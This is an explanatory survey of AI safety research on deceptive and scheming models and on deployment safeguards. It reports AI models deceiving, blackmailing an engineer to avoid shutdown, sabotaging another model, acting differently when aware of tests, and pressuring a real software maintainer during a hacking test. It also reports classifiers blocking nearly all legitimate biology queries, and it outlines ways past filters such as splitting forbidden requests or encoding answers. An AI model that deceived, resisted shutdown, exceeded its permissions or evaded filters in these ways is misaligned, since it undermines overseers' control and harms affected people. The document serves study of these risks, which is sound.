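In the main training tasks, the model could finish only by secretly breaking a rule, and the right response was to refuse and report the problem. Other tasks looked almost identical but had an honest solution, so a model that refused everything would do badly. The researchers then tested the models in 26 environments that included many kinds of deception not covered in training, such as sabotage and deliberately doing badly on a test.

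The rate of covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers read the reasoning behind every suspected case and counted only the unambiguous ones. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the figures. The trained models usually cited the specification, correctly, as their reason for being honest.

This is evidence against a strong version of Soares's claim, since training on one narrow kind of rule-breaking carried over to many others. The remaining failures fit the claim better. Sometimes the model reasoned as if the specification did not exist, and sometimes it cited the rule against lying and then lied. Very rarely, it invented a principle that required it to lie.

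At a rate of 0.4%, a model would still take about four covert actions in a thousand tasks like these, down from about 130. The researchers designed the tests to be tempting, so ordinary work should produce fewer.

In another experiment, the researchers first used invented scenarios to train o4-mini to secretly sabotage GPT-5, which was still hypothetical at the time. They then gave o4-mini the anti-scheming training. It became much less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it did, it was more likely to do so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage in advance and emailed people about it afterwards. The training had removed the secrecy more thoroughly than the aim, which makes the aim easier to detect. However, the researchers could still construct scenarios where the model sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

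The avoidance also weakened slightly with further training. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which used over 100 times as much computation as the anti-scheming training, the rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original rate of almost 9%. The share of cases in which the model cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and the model more often wrote that finishing the task mattered more to it than avoiding secrecy.

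### Honesty and tests of honesty

Results like these could mean that the model learned not to lie in general, or only when it seems to be taking a test of honesty. After the training, o3 stated about 5% of the time in its reasoning that it was being tested for honesty or alignment, up from about 2%.

The researchers edited the models' reasoning to test whether this awareness affected behaviour. When they deleted remarks about being tested and let the model continue, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into reasoning that lacked them, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. Awareness of the test therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but probably not most of it, since inserting the remarks cut covert actions by only a quarter, whereas the training had cut them thirtyfold. However, the researchers could edit only written reasoning, and a model may be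 aware of a test without mentioning it.

Ordinary training raised awareness of being tested more than the anti-scheming training did. A different OpenAI model, which had received no safety training, remarked on being tested in 2% of cases early in reinforcement learning and in 20.6% late in it. Hobbhahn regards the experiment with o3 and o4-mini as the easy version of the problem. A model that already knows it is being trained against scheming can work out what answer its trainers want and give it for that reason, and the training will then reward it for doing so.

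The original o3's reasoning also suggests an answer to Xu's question. The model seemed to have a strong inclination to finish tasks and some knowledge that it shouldn't lie. When these conflicted, it sometimes argued that lying was acceptable in this particular case. Hobbhahn compares this to motivated reasoning in people, but stresses that the researchers had not studied it in detail. If the comparison is right, a model can get around an aversion without graphs, by redescribing a lie in ordinary English as something the rule doesn't cover.

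An excuse written in English can still be hard for a monitor to follow. The researchers found o3's reasoning much harder to follow than published excerpts suggest. o3 used words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways they couldn't interpret, and its longest piece of reasoning was about as long as *Macbeth*.

### Teaching the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a well-known failure of its Claude 4 models. In a set of fictional scenarios, an AI agent could protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed the engineer.

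In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools such as email, and it hadn't prepared the models well to act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools to some of those conversations and varied the background instructions. Training on the modified conversations improved behaviour in the agent scenarios faster. Neither a different name nor a list of unused tools makes blackmail more acceptable, so the avoidance had attached partly to irrelevant details. This is a much cruder failure than the one in Soares's story.

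Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of training data. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
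| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had little effect until the responses also gave reasons. Training on conversations in which an AI gives advice took far less text, even though the AI in them faces no dilemma of its own and takes no action. The most important step in preparing these conversations was the last, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

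The model trained on advice also did better on a broad automated audit than the models trained on dilemmas like those in the tests. Anthropic had trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on cases like the test can hide misalignment without removing much of it.

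The results partly support both sides of the argument about *Deep Deceptiveness*. Avoidance trained on particular situations carried over little to others, as Soares would expect. Training that explained why an action was wrong did carry over to situations it had not mentioned, as the commenters hoped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not written to target blackmail. Such improvements also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

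Most of these experiments used small and medium-sized models, and a low score on a fixed set of tests can't rule out failures elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Soares's argument is mainly about such cases, where dishonesty helps with the task. It may be much harder to train a model out of a shortcut that keeps working than out of blackmail in a contrived story.

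### An attack during a security test

Some of the evidence comes from real events. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI agents could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some of the safety filters. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the technical report's finding of 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges.

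In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge with a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software the target relies on. It created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

According to the technical report, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, any aversion to attacking real people might not have applied. If it knew the maintainer was a real outsider, any such aversion was too weak to outweigh the challenge.

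Anthropic investigated other incidents involving its models and found two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Biased reasoning resembles o3's habit of finding special cases, because in both the model describes its situation as one the prohibition doesn't cover. A reckless model can describe the situation accurately and still give the task more weight than the harm.

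In the AISI test, hacking was the assignment and some of the filters were off, so the test can't show how often Mythos 5 would have done this in ordinary use. It does suggest that developers should check a model's avoidance with tasks where the model has something to gain by doing what it was trained to avoid.

### Making deception useless to the system

Suppression tries to keep an AI from using an advantage, such as what it could gain by deceiving its operators, but leaves that advantage in place. A developer could instead try to remove the advantage. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes an AI that could safely give unlimited thought to whether to deceive its operators, because the correct answer would be no.

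Ofria eventually did something similar with the simulated organisms. The program began to track how fast each lineage reproduced and to eliminate any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors, in the main environment as well as in the test. Fast reproduction then gave no advantage in either environment, so organisms gained nothing by hiding it. Ofria could do this because he cared about a single number, the reproduction rate, which a program could measure at all times.

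Hobbhahn thinks scheming comes from reinforcement learning on badly designed tasks. If cheating is the best way to earn a reward, adding a penalty for lying teaches the model to cheat in ways the grader misses. Hobbhahn hopes researchers will be able to inspect a training task and predict whether it will encourage scheming, but thinks they are very far from that.

A well-designed task removes the advantage only within that task. To remove it in general, a developer would have to change what the AI wants. If the AI wants its operators to understand what it is doing, a plan that misleads them is a failure, however quickly it gets the experiments done and however it is described, because the aim concerns what happens to the operators. In the earlier notation, deception lowers *V* itself, so the AI gains nothing by translating the plan into a graph. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recommends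 this approach. An AI with such an aim would use its ability to predict consequences to notice when it was about to mislead someone. According to the essay, researchers might learn to find an AI's objectives inside the network and train on those directly, though this would probably be difficult.

Making the fact false in this way is what Soares equates with solving the whole alignment problem. Let *G* be what the AI would gain in some situation by deceiving its operators, judged by its other aims, and let *H* be how much it minds being dishonest. Deception is a bad idea for the AI whenever *H* is greater than *G*. A developer can ensure this in two ways:

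- *G* is never above zero. The operators would then never use the truth to stop something that the AI wants, so the AI has to want what they want, which is alignment.
- *H* is always large enough. The AI then needs a concept of dishonesty that matches its operators' concept even in odd cases, such as waiting for a certain weekday to send a long list. It also has to care about honesty enough to outweigh whatever else is at stake, and to go on caring as it learns and changes.

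Soares thinks that building an AI whose aims are simply good for humanity is implausibly difficult, and that nobody should attempt it on the first try.

The second option may not require complete alignment. Karnofsky argued that an AI doesn't have to share all of humanity's values to avoid obviously dangerous actions, and a commenter on *Deep Deceptiveness* suspected that honesty is a simple enough aim for careful early training to instil. Kutasov and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, because models that learned reasons behaved better in unfamiliar situations. However, they describe aligning superintelligent AI as an unsolved problem.

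Partial success would also help. If a company accepts late but accurate reports without penalising the agent, the agent has one less reason to lie about a deadline. An agent that cares somewhat about honesty also needs a stronger reason to lie. Both leave fewer situations in which only trained avoidance prevents deception.

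## Restricting where and how a system is deployed

A developer can also choose where to deploy a finished system, what it can read and do, and who can use it. These restrictions limit the context the system receives and its opportunities to draw inferences, but they don't change its weights.

### Rebuilding a concept that unlearning removed

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, explain why training can't do the whole job with an example about animals. A model knows six simple features (ear, eye, tail, big, striped, gallops) and uses them to define three animals:

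| Animal | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cat | Has ears, eyes and a tail |
| Tiger | A cat that is big and striped |
| Zebra | Big, striped and gallops |

Suppose that the developer forbids any use of the model to reason about tigers, and unlearns the concept perfectly. The model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can therefore write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can answer questions about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove the concept of stripes, and the model could then no longer reason about zebras. In terms of deductive closure, unlearning removed a rule but left the facts, and the prompt restored the rule.

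With *M* for the original model, *M*′ for the unlearned one and *x* for a question about the target, the claim is that

*M*′(prompt + *x*) ≈ *M*(*x*)

Better unlearning wouldn't help. At best it would produce a model equivalent to one that had never trained on tigers, and that model could use the user's definition just as well. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for example, did well when given the right abstract. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs for as long as people use it.

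The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and its strength depends on what knowledge the model is missing. A user who can define a tiger already knows what a tiger is. In the paper's more serious example, a model has lost the word "bomb" but kept the chemistry, and the user describes a substance with the right properties. Anyone can write that description, and the model supplies the difficult part. If the missing knowledge is the difficult part, such as a laboratory procedure that few people know, most users can't supply it. An agent with a search tool might still find it while looking for something else.

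Shumailov and colleagues also consider teaching the model that a subject is off limits. The developer would have to foresee every harmful use, and refusals can give information away. If a model explains most chemical recipes but declines one, a malicious user learns which recipe to pursue.

### Harmless answers that add up

A filter that checks each answer separately can let through every part of something forbidden. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its functions are harmless on their own, so a user can request them in separate conversations and assemble the program afterwards. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, or find out from the model. A user can also ask for an answer in a code that the filter can't read. A developer could rule out both methods only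 by limiting the model to a list of approved inputs and outputs, which would remove most of its usefulness. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem, where nobody expects a perfect barrier and people reduce the risk by controlling access and monitoring users.

In a later paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out what a guarantee would cost. They measure how much an answer raises a malicious user's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak an amount *L*, and the provider wants the expected leak per answer to stay below ε. One way to achieve this is to send the model's real answer with probability

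*t* = min(ε / *L*, 1)

and an empty reply the rest of the time. An honest user then gets only a fraction *t* of the model's usefulness. If *L* is 2 bits and ε is 0.1 bits, the model answers 5% of questions. If the provider wants the same limit to cover 20 questions together, and the answers leak independently, each may leak only a twentieth as much and the model answers one question in 400.

No company would sell such a product, but the paper also proves that, under any defence that bounds leakage in this way, honest users can learn a lot only if what they want to know differs from what the attacker wants to know, or if the answers mostly support permitted conclusions. Such a defence therefore most restricts people whose legitimate work is close to the forbidden subject.

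An agent can also combine harmless pieces of information. If it reads one fact in a project file and another in an email, a filter may pass both and be unable to block the conclusion, because the agent draws it internally.

### What a developer can restrict

Restrictions on tasks, on information and tools, and on users address different threats, so a developer can't assume that one can replace another.

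| What the developer restricts | Threat it reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks the system works on | The system works out the target knowledge by itself | Many of the most valuable tasks are full of hints |
| The information and tools it has | Missing facts arrive in the context, or the system acts on a conclusion | The system needs much of the same information to do its job |
| The people who can use it | Someone misuses the system | Access leaks, and the system can still draw inferences for permitted users |

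### Choosing the work

Soares expects a capable AI to work out what its developers withhold, but made an exception for carefully chosen deployments. An AI that only proves theorems in a formal language never reads facts, such as those about shadows in Egypt, from which it could infer what was withheld. A program checks its proofs, so it has no reviewers to persuade and gains nothing by writing a misleading proof. An AI that runs a building project deals with inspectors, deadlines and progress reports, so it could gain from misleading people.

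Since weak hints add up, a developer could keep tasks short and stop the system from carrying notes between them. Of the restrictions on deployment, this one is aimed most directly at the system's own inferences. But it gives up the long projects at which the newest systems excel. Hints are also hard to count in advance, because a detail that is useless to one system may be informative to its successor.

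Customers choose the tasks for a general-purpose model, but the company that sells it can exclude some. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the Claude Fable models hand a narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development to a weaker model, including designing specialised chips and distributed training systems. Whatever the reason for this rule, a model would probably read most about how developers train and test models while working on AI development.

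Anthropic first applied a limit on AI research to Fable 5 without telling users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic reversed that policy by the day after the launch, following a backlash from researchers and developers. Users can't plan around a hidden restriction and may mistake it for a lack of ability, so a researcher measuring what the model can do would get the wrong result.

### Controlling information and tools

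Content filters check what enters and leaves a model. Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they take extra computation and some attacks get past them. According to Anthropic's help page, the company's filters for the Fable models check everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results. They can therefore catch a dangerous document that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. *UnUnlearning* describes how such a document can reintroduce a removed concept.

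These filters screen for subjects that someone has already identified as dangerous. In Soares's story, the laboratory AI learned how to get a long list past its operators from records of past delays, which the filters wouldn't block. The laboratory could withhold those records, but then the AI couldn't use them to discover that a machine was faulty.

A developer can also restrict what a system can do with its conclusions. Sandboxing prevents an agent from acting directly on the outside world, such as by posting to the internet or editing a computer's files. A sandbox without internet access would have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from pressuring the maintainer of a real software project during the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, but it wouldn't have changed the model's tendency to try. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can't always use sandboxing, because some jobs require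 the system to act in the world, such as booking a flight or repairing a live website.

### Choosing the users

In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this strength to the model's general ability with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its weak points. Using training to remove the security skill, instead of restricting the release, would probably have damaged that general ability.

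Anthropic instead used Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later extended the project to about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction sounded necessary and expected such capabilities to spread before long.

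A head start is only useful if people can repair flaws faster than others learn to find them. Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is verifying, disclosing and patching them. The model can help with some of this work, and many partners use it to write patches.

The restriction reportedly failed on its first day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat, including one who worked for an Anthropic contractor, had been using the model since its announcement. The group guessed where the model was located from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Developers fear that a model could work out withheld facts in the same way. Anthropic said it was investigating, and the group had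 reportedly not used the model for attacks.

David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, considered a leak nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. For example, if 3,000 people have access and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Adding partners lets more people benefit from the model but also raises this risk.

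Vetting users also does not limit what a system works out for itself. When Mythos 5 attacked the open-source project, the people running it were government testers authorized to use it.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model as both Claude Mythos 5, which went to Glasswing partners with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5, which went to the public with classifiers. These classifiers are separate AI systems that check for requests related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user sees a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

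When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. Anthropic also offered outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Over 1,000 hours of testing produced none, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such techniques, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

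Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that spread over many requests. Glukhov and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring in 2023. It addresses the weakness of judging answers one at a time, but an attacker can still divide the questions among several accounts or several companies' models.

These safeguards do not suppress any knowledge in Fable 5's weights. They work only if the classifier recognises the request and the weaker model is less capable of causing harm. The developer has to recheck the second condition whenever it upgrades the weaker model. By December 2026, Opus 5 was handling the biology requests and Opus 4.8 was still handling the hacking requests.

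Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

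In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

### The cost to legitimate work

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless, because a wide margin makes dangerous requests less likely to get through. For Fable 5, the margin in biology was so wide that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5, a weaker model, by about 85%. This mainly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or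 schoolwork, and healthcare workers with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

This matches Glukhov and colleagues' result about who is made worse off. The purpose of a request is often unclear from the request alone. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning a poisoning might ask questions similar to theirs.

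The problem is worse because attackers are rare. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly stopping 1% of the others. It would stop about 1,000 honest requests for every malicious one.

Vetting users can reduce this drawback. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A virologist could then work normally without also getting help with hacking. However, the arrangement depends on the vetting, and each new participant might misuse or share the access.

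Restrictions at deployment have a clear advantage over filtering the training data because the developer can reverse them. Anthropic corrected an overly broad rule by retraining a small classifier over several weeks. If it had left biology out of Fable 5's training data, the model would have lacked that knowledge even for vetted researchers, and restoring it would have required training the main model further.

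### Models that anyone can download

Nearly all these options depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. They then choose its tasks, connect its tools and decide who else gets a copy. They can also leave out any external classifier, and the developer can't see what they ask.

Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing weights is irreversible. Hosting sites can take a model down, which discourages casual misuse. But people who have already downloaded it can keep and share it, and the developer can't force them to install a correction. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for everyone within days of its launch because nobody outside the company had a legitimate copy of the weights.

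A developer can delay these losses with a staged release, giving the model to larger and larger groups and looking for problems before publishing the weights. After publication, the only technical protection that stays with every copy is what training put into the weights. Filtering and unlearning are therefore especially important for open-weight models, even though users can still get around them.

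Open weights also limit how long other restrictions are useful. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a company that restricts a dangerous capability has less than a year before a model without such controls has a similar one. Theft of the company's model weights could shorten that time. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

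Open weights also have substantial benefits. Researchers with little money can study such models and adapt them, for instance to languages that large companies neglect, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

### Laws and official guidance

Official documents from 2025 and 2026 treat restricted release as an ordinary safety measure. They contain much less about removing knowledge.

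The fullest treatment is in the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but this chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models (European Commission, 2025). A signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable has to reduce them before going further. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code, lists filtering the training data and staging access among the possible measures. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes staged access as starting with registered users and opening up after successful monitoring. The code offers these measures as examples and doesn't require every signatory to adopt them.

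The code's reporting rules may matter more for suppression. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must describe all its safety measures and their limitations. The code's example of a limitation is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to spot. The signatory must also describe foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would fail, and update its report if new tools, further training or more computation materially change what the model can do. A company that relied on the model lacking certain knowledge would therefore have reason to revisit its case after giving the model a search tool. But the rules don't set a standard for how thoroughly knowledge must be removed, or a test of whether the model could work it out again.

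The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidance. It advises developers to rely on keeping a model confidential only if they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access, and to adjust or halt development if that risk rises. The reported leak of Mythos Preview is the sort of event this advice covers. The draft also recommends gathering evidence that safeguards work before relying on them, and suggests dividing complex tasks into pieces to make testers' work easier. It concerns people who misuse models, so it offers little help with a system that works out something unwelcome during permitted work.

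The export controls of June 2026 were much more forceful, but they restricted users by nationality and did not require Anthropic to remove any knowledge. Anthropic later promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. It also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues' wider survey found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

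## Limiting what a system models about the world

Filtering works better on a whole field than on a single fact. Several researchers would take this much further and keep a capable AI from forming any detailed picture of people, other minds, or the world its developers live in. An AI that knows nothing about reviewers can't plan how to get a long list of experiments past them. Soares thought such a limit might work if developers also chose the AI's job carefully.

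### An AI that doesn't model minds

Yudkowsky's version is the "behaviorist genie", described in an undated entry of the same name on Arbital, a website for technical explanations. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for its users. A behaviorist genie may understand matter and machines in any depth, but it may represent minds only with models from an approved list. The name refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people do without discussing their inner lives.

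Yudkowsky thinks this restriction could reduce several dangers at once. An AI with only crude models of its programmers would be bad at deceiving or manipulating them, and one that couldn't think in detail about AI would find it harder to redesign itself. It also wouldn't simulate a person so accurately that the simulation could suffer. Developers would still have to solve most of the problem of making the AI accept correction.

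One way to build such a system is to have it notice when a question is turning into one about a mind and then switch to an approved model. The other is to use only algorithms that the developers understand, with little ability to model people and no ability to improve themselves. The first design needs a reliable way to tell when the AI is modelling a human, and Yudkowsky counts modelling anything that humans have partly affected as modelling humans. That would cover the price of copper, the course of most rivers and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Alien civilisations are much easier to exclude. Nobody has seen any sign of them, so ignoring them shouldn't distort the rest of the AI's picture of the world.

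People could instead approve each new subject before the AI models it. Yudkowsky warns that the AI might propose a new one every second. If each check took a minute, 60 people would have to be checking at once.

Yudkowsky calls the restriction very severe. An AI that can't model minds can't help anyone work out what people value, even when it needs to know this to carry out an order properly.

### Trusting an answer that looks good

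Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that keeping people out of an AI's world model also makes the AI's work easier to check. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, and the designs look good. If the AI knows nothing about people, it could not have aimed to make the designs look good, so they probably are good. If it has an accurate model of human approval, it may have found designs that only look good. They compare this second AI to a student who prepared with past exam papers, whose score is a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject.

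Suppose that half of an AI's designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 5% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 95% chance of being good. If the AI has learned what reviewers like, so that they approve 80% of its bad designs, the chance falls to 53%.

Keeping a system from modeling people doesn't remove this problem completely. Developers who reject flawed designs and adjust the AI until they see no more flaws are also selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only when someone audits and debugs the system.

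They also worry that a programming mistake could reverse the AI's objective. An AI built to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but an AI built to satisfy human preferences would work to frustrate them. Other parties could exploit an AI that cares about human values by threatening what people value.

With a system that doesn't model people, somebody has to turn each useful job into a precise task that doesn't mention them, and such specifications usually leave out something people care about. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even a superb theorem prover wouldn't obviously lead to a better future. They don't consider their arguments decisive, but they think developers should build systems that model people either very well or not at all, and should decide early which.

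Garrabrant later discussed the idea with Rohin Shah of DeepMind. Garrabrant thought that after 20 years of work, developers who inspect an AI's internals might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he saw no hope of telling legitimate thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Shah was more optimistic about inspection. He also saw a drawback to avoiding human models, because people can't closely supervise how an AI reasons without teaching it something about themselves. In Shah's view, the amount an AI learns about people depends mainly on its task, so he favoured pushing AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

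### Training only on science and mathematics

Evan Hubinger's STEM AI, proposed in 2020, would learn only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also use tools to inspect the network's internals and check that it isn't modeling anything else. Such an AI might help cure major diseases without modeling people well enough to be good at tricking them.

Hubinger sees a gap in the plan, because an AI that thinks only about its assigned problems might solve one of them by building a second AI, which might think about anything. Something similar happens in Soares's story about the laboratory. To close the gap, Hubinger would either prevent the network from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal or limit any such search to the immediate task.

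STEM AI also can't do alignment research, since that involves thinking about people. Hubinger thinks this could leave the world more vulnerable, because the technology STEM AI invents might make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any easier to align. Developers could use the system for something that might help, such as emulating a human brain, but Hubinger is unsure whether that would work.

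### Raising an AI in another world

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes raising AI agents in a simulated world, or "simbox", where they would learn a great deal about minds but nothing about ours. Each agent would have to cooperate and compete with others. The simplest simbox is a text adventure narrated by a language model. More advanced ones would look like the game Minecraft, and eventually like *The Matrix*, usually with magic in place of technology. The agents would have no words for computation or simulation, and little or no information beyond a score would leave the simbox.

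Cannell's aim is to find out whether a given design produces agents that help others after becoming powerful. Developers would then use a successful design to train a new agent in the real world. Cannell wants to prevent evaluation awareness, where agents know they are being tested, because it would make the results meaningless.

Cannell doubts that intelligence alone would let an agent discover that it is in a simulation. A genius raised in a village around 400 BC might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato. Eratosthenes measured the Earth only about 160 years later, but he could observe the Earth, whereas an agent in a simbox can't observe our world. Developers who filter documents leave in related facts from which a model might infer the missing ones, but the developers of a simbox control everything the agent can observe.

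They could still leak modern information, because a language model that narrates the world has learned from modern text and might mention a computer or use a modern phrase. Talkie learned about later history from smaller leaks than these.

Cannell worries more about religion. Human societies have repeatedly come to believe in judgement after death, and an agent with that belief would have a reason to behave well whatever it valued. In a simbox, the belief would also be roughly true. Cannell suggests designing worlds whose inhabitants have no such beliefs, or believe in a judgement based on arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness.

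A harder problem comes after testing, because the agent that developers finally train in the real world will learn about computers, companies and its own situation. The simbox results apply to it only if the simulated agents' good behaviour didn't depend on their ignorance, and developers can't test that in the simbox without ending the ignorance. The simulated agents also can't do useful research for us. Cannell accepts that a realistic agent's abilities are limited by what it has had the chance to learn, and relies on this to keep the tests safe.

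### Whether science reveals its authors

A STEM AI would need a large amount of scientific text, and people wrote nearly all of it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. Chemistry papers name their authors and thank their funders, and textbook exercises get harder at a pace that suits students. Filtering individual tokens could remove names and asides while keeping the chemistry, but it couldn't hide the choice of subjects. Research on blood pressure, wheat yields and concert hall acoustics would still reveal that humans have blood, grow crops and can hear.

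A well-filtered STEM AI would probably infer that it has overseers, because scientific text contains many hints that somebody sets the problems. But such text contains hardly any hints about individual overseers' habits, such as which reviewers skim long lists, so the AI would have much less information for working out what they overlook and how to deceive them.

A system could learn more about the world from its rewards, because reinforcement learning gradually teaches an AI what its graders like. It would learn much less from a program that checks mathematical proofs, so this approach is easiest to apply in mathematics.

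Some training data has no human author. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules by playing against itself, and protein language models learn from sequences that evolution produced. Neither kind of system learns anything about people, and each works only in a very narrow domain.

### A model that had read little about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the effect of removing discussion of AI from a language model's training data. Their filter discarded documents that matched a list of terms about AI or hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and told each one that it was an AI assistant. The models then chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The bad action might, for example,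 help the AI avoid being shut down.

For comparison, the researchers trained other models on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents describing AIs behaving badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the total and covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | First set | Second set |
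|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
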